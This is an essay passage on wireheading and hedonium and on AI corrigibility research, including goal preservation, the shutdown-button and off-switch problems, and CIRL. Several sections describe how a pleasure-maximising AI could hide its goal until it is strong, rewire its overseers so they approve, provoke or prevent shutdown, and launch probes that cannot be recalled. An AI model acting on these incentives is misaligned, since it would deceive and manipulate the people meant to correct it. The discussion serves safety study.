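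His experiment is weak evidence for such a large claim. Only 24 students answered the prison version, and their answers may mainly reflect a wish to avoid prison. Just over half of those who knew nothing about their real lives still chose reality. Basil Smith has argued that people are reluctant to leave because they want to keep their existing relationships. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a later survey study, takes up his suggestion that this may be rational.

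The Boris story shows more clearly how much the status quo affects people's choices. The share of people choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the balanced one. Weijers attributes about 16 of those points to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to balancing the status quo. Attachment to the familiar therefore has a real effect, but it explains less than a third of the change.

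Irrelevant concerns influenced many of the refusals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine had ignored one of his conditions, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others cited their responsibilities to other people. Philosophers seem no better at accepting the conditions. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested both groups and found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople had failed to imagine the scenario as described.

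Rowland's result is the best evidence that people value reality for its own sake. When both lives held equal pleasure, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris. The encyclopedia objects that they had no option to call the two lives equally good. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. It is harder to answer the objection that someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts should still choose reality when the pleasure is equal, because of the 1% chance that something else counts too.

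Rowland concludes that many people think reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more. This fits the other results well, since most of Weijers's participants gave up reality for Boris when he would be much happier without it, and most of Rowland's kept it when he would not be much happier.

Hindriks and Douven's pill is closer to human wireheading than Nozick's machine is, because it changes how life feels without changing the person's picture of the world. About half their participants would take it, and 89% would take another pill that improved their general functioning. Inglis found much less support for hedonium, at 5.3%, but her question did not separate whether the future would be good from whether we should try to bring it about. Someone who thought universal bliss would be wonderful but wrong to force on anyone might well have answered no, and others may have pictured a world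 of heroin addicts.

None of these surveys can establish what is good, but they are more relevant to whether an AI may impose pleasure on people. A refusal still counts if it comes from status quo bias, just as doctors may not operate on a competent adult against her will even if they think her fear of hospitals is irrational. So even if hedonism is true, an AI has a reason not to connect the 84% of Weijers's students who turned down Nozick's machine. By the same reasoning, it should not force the other 16% out of the machine.

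### What a hedonist can say for hedonium

The hedonist has to explain why people care about reality if it has no value of its own. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to plug into Nozick's experience machine. If this means that people are always secretly seeking pleasure, it is hard to defend, because most people in Nozick's scenario choose the less pleasant option. A more modest version is that a habit of checking whether things are real has usually served people well. Someone with false friends, for example, tends to suffer for it eventually. People keep this habit when they consider the machine, even though false friends would never hurt them there.

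The case for a universe of pure pleasure begins with a point that hedonism's critics concede. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an agent that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, and concludes that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist. Knowledge and achievement seem to need an experience to give them value, while pleasure seems to need nothing else. A person who wakes in a good mood for no reason is better off than one who wakes in a bad mood for no reason. Hedonists infer that the other goods are valuable because of how they make people feel.

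Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that lacks boredom and replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. He finds this future worthless. A hedonist can reply that only the person imagining this future finds it tedious, since the mind itself isn't bored. Repetition also doesn't make pain matter less. A toothache is just as bad for the person who has it even if millions of others have had exactly the same one. If a million identical pains are a million times as bad as one, it is natural to think that a million identical pleasures are a million times as good as one.

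Hedonium might also be far better than any pleasure people have known. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) quote Fyodor Dostoevsky, who thought one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness that came with his epilepsy. They suspect him of exaggerating but point out that other kinds of mind might be capable of much more than a human brain is. A universe of hedonium would also contain no suffering, whereas today, by their account, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year.

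This is a serious case, but hedonism about welfare doesn't by itself imply that we should fill the universe with hedonium, because it concerns only how well each life goes. A hedonist must also believe that creating happy minds makes the world better, and some theories of population ethics limit when it does. On a critical-level view, for example, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and it subtracts value if its welfare falls below that threshold.

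Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10 units of pleasure in a lifetime and each hedonium circuit produces 0.01 units a second. A circuit that runs for 100 seconds before the AI replaces it with a new mind produces 1 unit, which is 9 below the threshold, so a billion of them have a total value of −9 billion. If each ran for a day, it would produce 864 units, and a billion of them would be worth about 854 billion. A hedonist with this view would call the first kind of hedonium a disaster, even though every moment of it was blissful.

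### Pearce's alternative to wireheading

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, but he distinguishes this from wireheading. Wireheads feel the same pleasure whatever happens, so they have no reason to get up, avoid danger or change their minds. Pearce instead proposes "gradients of bliss". Engineers would raise the whole range of people's moods, but people would still respond to good and bad news.

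The proposal raises the whole range of moods but keeps the variation within it, which preserves the motivation and insight that constant bliss would destroy. On an invented scale, ordinary moods might range from −10 to +10 and engineered ones from 20 to 40. A woman who lost her job might fall from 36 to 24. She would still feel better than anyone does now, but she would notice from the drop that something was wrong and have a reason to act. She could also still value her friends more than trivial things.

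*Wireheading Done Right* (2016), a sympathetic essay, explains why cruder methods of wireheading fail. With most drugs, each dose works less well than the last, and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but a person who is suffering may feel compelled to keep pressing the button. Even a lasting version of the energetic pleasure that stimulants give might narrow someone's interests and make her future self feel like a stranger, so that she stopped saving for retirement. The essay proposes combining psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods, but it is speculative, and nobody has shown that the combination would work.

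Nozick's objections have little force against Pearce's proposal, because the people in it live in the real world, do real things and have characters of their own. A preference theorist could accept the proposal if those people chose it, and an objective-list theorist could accept it because people would keep their knowledge and friendships. But an AI that raised everyone's mood overnight without asking would still be overriding their choices, even if most were glad of it afterwards.

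An AI that maximised pleasure would not stop at the gradients of bliss that Pearce proposes. A mind whose moods are spread evenly between 20 and 40 on a pleasure scale averages 30, so holding it at 40 would produce a third more pleasure. The abilities that use the gradients, such as planning and judgement, also consume energy that could produce more pleasure. Designers who wanted Pearce's future would have to include motivation and insight in the AI's goal.

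### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky would say that leaving out values other than pleasure could ruin the outcome. Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a world with little that is good by the right ones. He thinks several omissions would be fatal, though he doesn't claim that all would be. He describes a mind without boredom, and another that seeks the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has done so. The second mind acts as its own experience machine by giving itself the feelings without the achievements. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

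In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines a more general argument for fragility. According to this argument, two sets of values may agree closely about the limited range of things that people can do today, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the two sets disagree. The future that scores highest by the wrong values is then no better by the right values than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith warns that the argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the disagreement arises.

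Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole value, such as boredom or contact with reality, which is not a very slight difference. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, for the point that these are errors of a specific kind. By contrast, an AI that cared about all the right things but gave friendship 10% too little weight might produce a future that we would like very much.

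If tiny differences in values were always fatal, the argument would apply to humans as well as AIs. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a universe of bliss or experience machines, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions that favoured slightly different versions of hedonium, and each would regard the other's universe as a waste. People's values might converge if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

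How much the two factions lose depends on what they disagree about. By its own standard, the first faction loses only 5% of what it wanted if hedonium-2 gives 95% as much pleasure per joule, but it loses everything if hedonium-2 feels nothing. A small difference in the wording of a definition can produce either result.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that moral systems agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity, but conflict when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism would then fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing songs of praise inside giant cubes made of semiprecious stones. An AI that improved hospitals and then stopped would not optimise far enough for the two to conflict.

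An AI might stop acquiring resources if its values saturated, meaning that more resources eventually added almost nothing by its own standard. If one galaxy gives an AI 99% of the value it could ever achieve, that AI has much less to gain from taking the others than one whose score doubles whenever its resources do. It may still pursue the last 1%, so saturation makes an extreme outcome less attractive to the AI but doesn't rule it out.

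Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. Their simplest model has five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

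Suppose that hedonium scores 1 for happiness and 0.01 on each of the other four factors. Multiplying the scores gives one hundred-millionth, so by this measure hedonium is almost worthless. Averaging them gives about 0.2, which is low but not negligible. If the scores are added and happiness has no upper limit, enough hedonium can outscore any other future, as stimulation did in the earlier example of pleasure and agency.

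The case for multiplying rests partly on examples from human lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who has everything else but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be much closer to that of an average life than an excellent one. But pain and depression make a person feel bad, so a hedonist can explain the example without multiplying anything. A better test would be someone who feels wonderful but has no freedom or friends, and people disagree about how well her life is going. Value fragility can't settle the argument over hedonium, because its strongest version assumes that pleasure alone is worth almost nothing.

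### Happiness machines and a galaxy for people

The disagreement matters more as technology improves. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, this future loses almost everything of value. They then imagine a future of people who live rich lives of striving, understanding and friendship. If only conscious experience matters, that future wastes enormous resources that could have supported happiness machines. Either choice could be a mistake, and the people who made it might be content with the result.

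In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that designers have told an AI to do whatever is morally right, and that this turns out to mean producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and we would probably all die. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium. He is inclined to prefer this compromise and thinks the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

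The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *Superintelligence Odds and Ends II*, Häggström (2014) argues that the preserve makes a difference only to the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to whether choosing it is right. The galaxy might hold 10^24 thriving beings as a preserve, or 10^45 even happier ones as hedonium. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve over hedonium would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

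Häggström is right that the small fraction of hedonium given up can't by itself justify preserving the Milky Way. If it were the only galaxy within reach, preserving it would give up all the possible hedonium instead of one part in a hundred billion, yet the same people and the same potential pleasure would be at stake. But he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for preserving the galaxy and might be persuaded by the argument from fractions.

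A better defence of preserving the Milky Way separates what is good from what is permissible. A murderer takes a life from someone who already has it, but declining to create the 10^45 happy beings takes nothing from anyone, because they don't exist. Converting the Milky Way, however, would kill everyone alive. A woman who gives away nearly all her money but keeps her house has given morality great weight, even though selling the house would do more good. A strict hedonistic utilitarian will reject this distinction, but someone else can believe that hedonium is the best possible use of a galaxy and still deny that anyone may kill the people who live there to create it.

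The preserve is much less satisfactory for people who want more than one galaxy of good lives. The table below compares four futures by three standards. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that hedonium yields 200 times as much pleasure per unit of energy as human lives. Each percentage is a share of the maximum value possible by that standard.

| Future | Hedonist who wants the most total pleasure | Person who wants as many rich lives as possible | Person satisfied with one galaxy of rich lives |
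|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 100% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Hedonium, with the Milky Way as a preserve | almost 100% | about 0% | 100% |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives | about 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Rich lives everywhere | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |

Bostrom's compromise therefore works very well between a hedonist and a person with modest ambitions. For the person in the middle column, it is almost as bad as hedonium everywhere. An equal split would be fairer to her, but the hedonist would lose half of the possible pleasure.

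Häggström sees no reason to rule out the possibility that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. If so, an AI with Bostrom's moral instruction would conclude that the best universe has no minds in it, and the preserve would contain the only suffering left. So agreeing in advance that pleasure is the only good would not guarantee a universe of pleasure.

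The preserve also doesn't fully answer the objection to imposing hedonium. People would keep control of their own bodies and their own galaxy, but somebody would still have decided what to do with all the others. A person's right to refuse an electrode is much stronger than any right to decide what happens to a galaxy she will never visit. Those galaxies belong to nobody, and no use of them will please everyone. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, some environmentalists would want to leave most of space untouched, while others would see every barren planet as a place where someone could have lived.

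## Why the outcome is hard to correct

Since people disagree about whether a universe of pleasure would be good, it would be sensible to try it on a small scale first and stop if it went badly. An AI with the goal of maximising pleasure might not stop, because it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal. If it alters human brains, it can make people approve who would otherwise have objected. If it replaces people with hedonium, nobody will be left to object, and whatever it has sent into space by then may be impossible to call back.

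### Judging a new goal by the old one

The designers of a pleasure maximiser might notice their mistake and try to give it a better goal, such as supporting as many rich human lives as possible. If hedonium yields 200 times as much pleasure per unit of energy as human lives, as in the earlier example, the machine can expect the change to eliminate 99.5% of the pleasure it would otherwise produce. Even if it understands why the designers want the change, it judges the two futures only by how much pleasure they contain, so it would rate the corrected one as far worse.

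The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions in this way unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. In his talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against its earlier goal, so an agent that loved books and could foresee this would guard against arsonists.

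Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". He avoids the word "drive" because the machine need not feel any urge, just as people have good reason to fill out their tax returns but no drive to do it. The argument applies only to final goals, those an agent pursues for their own sake. A pleasure maximiser would switch from electrodes to circuits if it discovered that circuits produced more pleasure, but it would not give up pleasure as its goal. Bostrom adds that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone destroys one copy, provided the others have the same goal, so unplugging a single machine may achieve nothing.

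The machine may also have a reason to hide its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent that learns what its programmers intended could act as they intended until it was powerful enough to resist correction, then return to its own goal. It has the most to gain from hiding its goal while it is weak, because that is when people can most easily correct it.

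The argument that a machine would resist correction assumes that it cares about the future, can foresee the effects of a new goal and can act to prevent the change. The machine must also consider how it would behave with the new goal. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent that ignored this did not avoid the user who could correct it.

Omohundro argues that advanced machines will come to fit this description even if nobody builds them that way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it acts as if it were maximising a single utility function. Omohundro therefore expects that a machine able to rewrite itself will remove the inconsistencies in its preferences, state its goal explicitly and guard it.

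Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that this follows. Consider an agent that refuses to lie now, even though the refusal will lead it to tell five lies later. It doesn't minimise lies over time, but its preferences at any one moment needn't be circular. The theorem makes no reference to time, so it doesn't rule out agents whose preferences change from one moment to the next. Such agents may lose something because their preferences change, but Carlsmith thinks the loss may be small. People who want more success often gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making their preferences more consistent. The argument for goal preservation is therefore strong for a machine that already maximises total pleasure into the distant future, but much weaker as a prediction about whatever machines people build.

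Even a pleasure maximiser might change its goal in some circumstances. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention goals that refer to the machine's own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate, and goals that take up so much memory that the rarely used parts aren't worth storing. Cases involving other agents are more relevant here. A machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make a deal with it. A pleasure maximiser could accept limits on its goal if the deal led to more pleasure than refusing would.

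Whether it would do so depends on its chances in a conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less reason to fight. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people offer the pleasure maximiser 10% of all resources for hedonium if it leaves the rest alone, and that a conflict would bring it everything or nothing. It does better to accept unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 10%. If they offer only the correction described above, which leaves 0.5% of the possible pleasure, it has a reason to fight at any chance above 0.5%. It would refuse both offers if it were certain to win.

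### When approval stops being evidence

A machine that can't stop its overseers from changing its goal may be able to change what they want. Yudkowsky's warning about checking code, which Loosemore quotes, describes a machine whose goal is to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code. Rewiring the programmers' brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code. Loosemore finds this odd because a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask before rewiring them.

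A machine with a rule that it must ask first would ask its programmers before rewiring them, but Yudkowsky's machine has no such rule. It maximises the programmers' satisfaction, and asking is only one way of raising it. If honest repairs would bring their satisfaction to 90 out of 100 and rewiring would bring it to 100, the machine will rewire them. If they would say no, it has no reason to ask beforehand.

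A pleasure maximiser might also win people's approval without aiming for it, as a by-product of stimulating their brains for pleasure. Heath's patient B-19 protested when the researchers took away the button he used to stimulate his brain, and someone receiving much better stimulation might sincerely defend it.

Sincere approval can still be worthless as evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people approve of their lives 90% of the time when things are going well for them and 20% of the time when things are going badly. An observer who considers both equally likely, and then hears someone approve, should raise the probability that things are going well from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If stimulation makes everyone approve regardless, the probability is 1 / (1 + 1), which is still 50%. The stimulated people might be doing very well, but nobody could find out by asking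 them.

Brain stimulation can make people want more of it without giving them much pleasure, so a population that begged to keep the current on might be enjoying it very little. Hedonists, too, therefore couldn't rely on those pleas as evidence that the outcome was good.

Someone therefore has to decide whether to go by what people thought before the change or what they think after it. Following the later judgement would justify any change that people approved of afterwards, including rewiring the programmers. But following the earlier one would rule out treating a man whose depression makes him refuse treatment, even if he would be grateful afterwards. The two judgements agree in many ordinary cases, such as Bostrom's example of someone who may not even like children but decides to have one, predicting that she will come to value it for its own sake.

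Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objected to judging a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants merely reflect what was available to them. He distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want different things. Martha Nussbaum has described poor women in rural India who were undernourished and had no clean water but did not protest until they learned that their lives could be different. In her view, their earlier acceptance did not show that they had enough.

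Elizabeth Barnes has warned against taking this reasoning too far. When disabled people say they value their lives as they are, others often dismiss this as adaptation, but disabled people may know more about their lives than their critics do.

Both points apply to wireheading. A woman who thinks about brain stimulation for a year, tries it and chooses to continue resembles someone who trains herself to want something new. Dismissing her opinion just because she has experienced the stimulation would be like the mistake Barnes describes. If a machine rewires a woman against her will, she is closer to the fox. Her case is worse in one respect, because a machine that maximises approval changes people's opinions on purpose, whereas nobody set out to change the fox's opinion of grapes.

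People's earlier judgement is useful for correcting a machine because the machine did not produce it, though it could still be mistaken. People could test it with a reversible trial, in which someone tries the stimulation, stops, and gives an opinion once the effects have worn off. Even this might not settle the matter, since Portenoy's patient repeatedly changed her mind about whether she wanted access to her device. A pleasure maximiser would also have little reason to allow the trial, because every hour with the current off would mean less pleasure.

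### When nobody is left to object

Wireheaded people could, in principle, recover and change their minds. But if an AI turns everything people need to live into hedonium, it kills everyone who might want the old world back, and the minds it creates need not have opinions about anything. LessWrong's wiki entry on the complexity of value quotes a warning that human values destroyed in this way would not return, because there would be "nothing left to want to bring" them back.

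Even if reversing the outcome were physically possible, a machine whose only goal is pleasure would have no reason to do it. The machine could keep a complete record of every human brain, along with the equipment to rebuild them all, and the people would still stay dead unless something else had a reason to bring them back.

The physical obstacle is how such a machine would spread. Bostrom argues that an AI without serious rivals would have a reason to launch von Neumann probes under almost any final goal, because a single successful probe could lead to the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about one planet could use the extra resources to defend it. The probes would spread outwards in a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light. At a constant speed, the sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, so people who took twice as long to respond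 would face eight times the volume.

Suppose the probes travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, and someone sends a message telling them to stop T years after they leave. Counting from the launch, the message catches up with the furthest probes after

t = T / (1 − v)

years. With a delay of ten years, this comes to 20 years for probes at half the speed of light, 1,000 years at 99% and 10,000 years at 99.9%. Because the universe is expanding, a message that leaves late enough will never reach the most distant ones. A spacecraft that had to stop the probes by force would never catch them if it travelled no faster than they did.

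Contacting the probes an AI had sent into space might not be enough to correct them, since probes that carry the original goal would have the same reason to ignore the message as the AI that built them. This scenario requires technology that doesn't exist, and Bostrom cautions that rival machines would complicate it. Distance would not be a problem if the AI never left Earth, but converting Earth alone would leave nobody to object.

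### Building a machine that accepts correction

Because mistakes might be hard to undo, some researchers want to start by making AI corrigible, meaning disposed to let its overseers change its goal or switch it off. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value. A hedonist and an opponent of hedonism could both want a machine that stops when told to, even if they still disagree about hedonism.

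Soares and colleagues define a corrigible AI as one that does more than obey a stop command. It tolerates or assists attempts to alter it, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and makes sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too. Without this last condition, stopping the original machine would not stop the probes it had built. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would be enough, because a machine with the wrong goal would search for ways to mislead people that the penalties didn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

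To make the problem precise, they consider an AI with a shutdown button. The AI follows its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and gets some fixed value from shutting down if somebody does. Suppose (again with invented figures) that it expects 100 units of value from running, and a 50% chance that people will press the button. Hiding its faults would reduce that chance to 10%, and doing something alarming would raise it to 90%. Either action would reduce the value it gets from running by 5 units.

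| Value of shutting down | Carry on openly | Hide faults | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

An AI that values shutting down too little deceives people to keep running, while one that values it too much may deliberately cause harm to get people to press the shutdown button. Honesty is the AI's best option only at a value between these, and that value changes whenever the AI's prospects change.

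One remedy, which Armstrong proposed, is to keep adjusting the value. In a simplified version that Soares and colleagues examine, the AI receives a compensation for each action a if someone later presses the button:

f(a) = (expected value of running, if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down, if somebody does)

The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it still shuts down on command, because the compensation doesn't depend on what it does after the press. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up even the smallest amount of value to change the chance of a press. But it won't give up any to keep the shutdown system working either, because before any press it acts exactly as if nobody will ever use the button. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the code for stopping on command whenever this saves any effort.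 A pleasure maximiser with this design would leave shutdown receivers off its probes if that saved a gram of weight.

The AI also gains if people press the button whenever things are going badly, because it values each action by what happens if nobody presses it. In an example from the paper, a coin gives the AI 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 units. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then goes unpressed only on heads.

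The opposite case is more worrying for human wireheading. Suppose an AI that maximises pleasure has an even chance of discovering a way to stimulate brains that is worth 100 units, and otherwise gets 10 from ordinary life. People will press the shutdown button only if it makes the discovery, so the outcome without a press is worth 10. If the AI alters people so that they almost never press the button, that value rises to about 55. The AI therefore has a strong reason to rewire the people in charge of the button, even though it is supposed to be indifferent to shutdown.

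Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved, and they point out that even "shutdown" needs a definition. If an AI is constructing a building, cutting off its control of the machinery might endanger people nearby. Similarly, an AI stimulating a million brains might harm them by suddenly stopping the current.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. Such an AI would have no use for a galaxy of hedonium, but it resembles the case in the bottom row of the table, so it might try to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this difficulty. They also argue that the goal has the benefit of creating trip wires, since an AI that gained a dangerous ability might reveal it by using it to shut itself down.

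### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know whether its plan would achieve that. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

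Suppose the robot plans to stimulate her brain, which is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to her. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which it is, she will allow the plan when it is worth +40 and stop it when it is worth −60, so letting her decide is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = +20. She uses the off switch only when stopping is better by the robot's own standard, so the robot leaves it alone.

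The value of waiting depends on how well she decides:

| Person who decides | Chance of allowing a good plan | Chance of allowing a bad plan | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 100% | 0% | +20 |
| Makes some mistakes | 90% | 20% | +12 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −5 |
| Altered always to approve | 100% | 100% | −10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. If she always allows good plans but sometimes allows bad ones, waiting is still the best choice in this example until her chance of allowing a bad one reaches two thirds. The robot has no reason to wait if her decision is unrelated to the plan's value.

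The bottom row corresponds to human wireheading, where the human would approve of anything. If the robot knows this, it does better to switch itself off. If it mistakes her approval for an informed decision, it will wait, expecting +20, and then carry out a plan worth −10 on average.

This robot has a good reason not to alter her, because that would reduce the value of waiting from +20 to −10. But this is true only if the robot's goal refers to what was good for her before the alteration. If the goal refers to whatever she ends up wanting, the robot might rewire her so that the plan is certain to be worth +40, which is better than +20. Designers who use this approach still have to decide whether the goal refers to her before or after the alteration.

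The robot must also be unsure of its goal. If it is certain that stimulating a person is worth +40, and there is a 10% chance that she will wrongly refuse, waiting for her approval is worth only 36, so the robot does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. A machine that is certain only pleasure matters would see anyone who objects to electrodes as like that toddler. Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful.

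*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors can remove the machine's reason to obey. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) An example from Soares and colleagues shows how this might happen. The programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies people. They assume they can correct it by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The AI investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better, but resists any attempt to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

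In the game's terms, this AI might value drugging people at +40 with one drug and +60 with the other. It doesn't consider −60 possible, so no objection could convince it that switching off would be better. The programmers needed it to be unsure whether satisfaction was the right goal, but it is only unsure about the drugs.

Even the right kind of uncertainty may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Carlsmith mentions scanning a person's brain as one way to learn her values. Once the machine has finished learning, it has no reason to defer to her, even if it is wrong about her values.

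### Following instructions

Carlsmith would rather not start with an AI that maximises anything over the long term. He contrasts an AI that follows instructions safely with a "sovereign" AI, whose values would have to be good enough for it to run the future without accepting correction. He thinks even a sovereign with exactly the right values would take control, because it could achieve more of what it values if nobody interfered.

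Carlsmith's instruction-following AI checks whether each possible action complies with its instructions, and rejects the action if it doesn't. If someone tells it to shut down, it does so, even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. If it instead tried to maximise how many instructions it followed over time, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, and perhaps to alter people so that they gave it easier instructions.

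This requires less of the AI's values. Carlsmith compares it to a program that recognises cats. The program may not sort pictures quite as a human would, and people can design pictures that fool it, but it can still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave safely, as long as the oddity doesn't cause danger in the situations it actually meets.

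The more plans an AI considers, the less error is tolerable in how it judges them. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in every thousand plans it considers. If it considers ten ordinary plans, it has about a 1% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. If it searches a billion plans for the one that produces the most pleasure, it will wrongly accept about a million, and the plan it chooses may well be one of these.

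Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, because people will want AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Instructions to obey the law and allow shutdown would then get in the way of success, and the AI might find a harmful plan that they didn't rule out. The instructions would need enough weight to keep the AI from overriding them, but too much weight might make it too cautious to be useful. He therefore also wants to restrict what AIs can do, so that an attempt to seize power would be difficult and might fail. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that it could work.

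He is hopeful partly because language models already follow instructions well. Some have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, but he thinks they did so mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, and not to pursue strange long-term goals. He warns that this could change fast.

An instruction-following AI could still begin wireheading people if someone carelessly told it to make everyone as happy as possible. Its overseers could then tell it to stop, and it would have no goal of its own that gave it a reason to refuse. But if it had already stimulated the overseers' brains, they might tell it to carry on. Before asking it to make anyone happy, they would need to forbid it from altering the people who instruct it.
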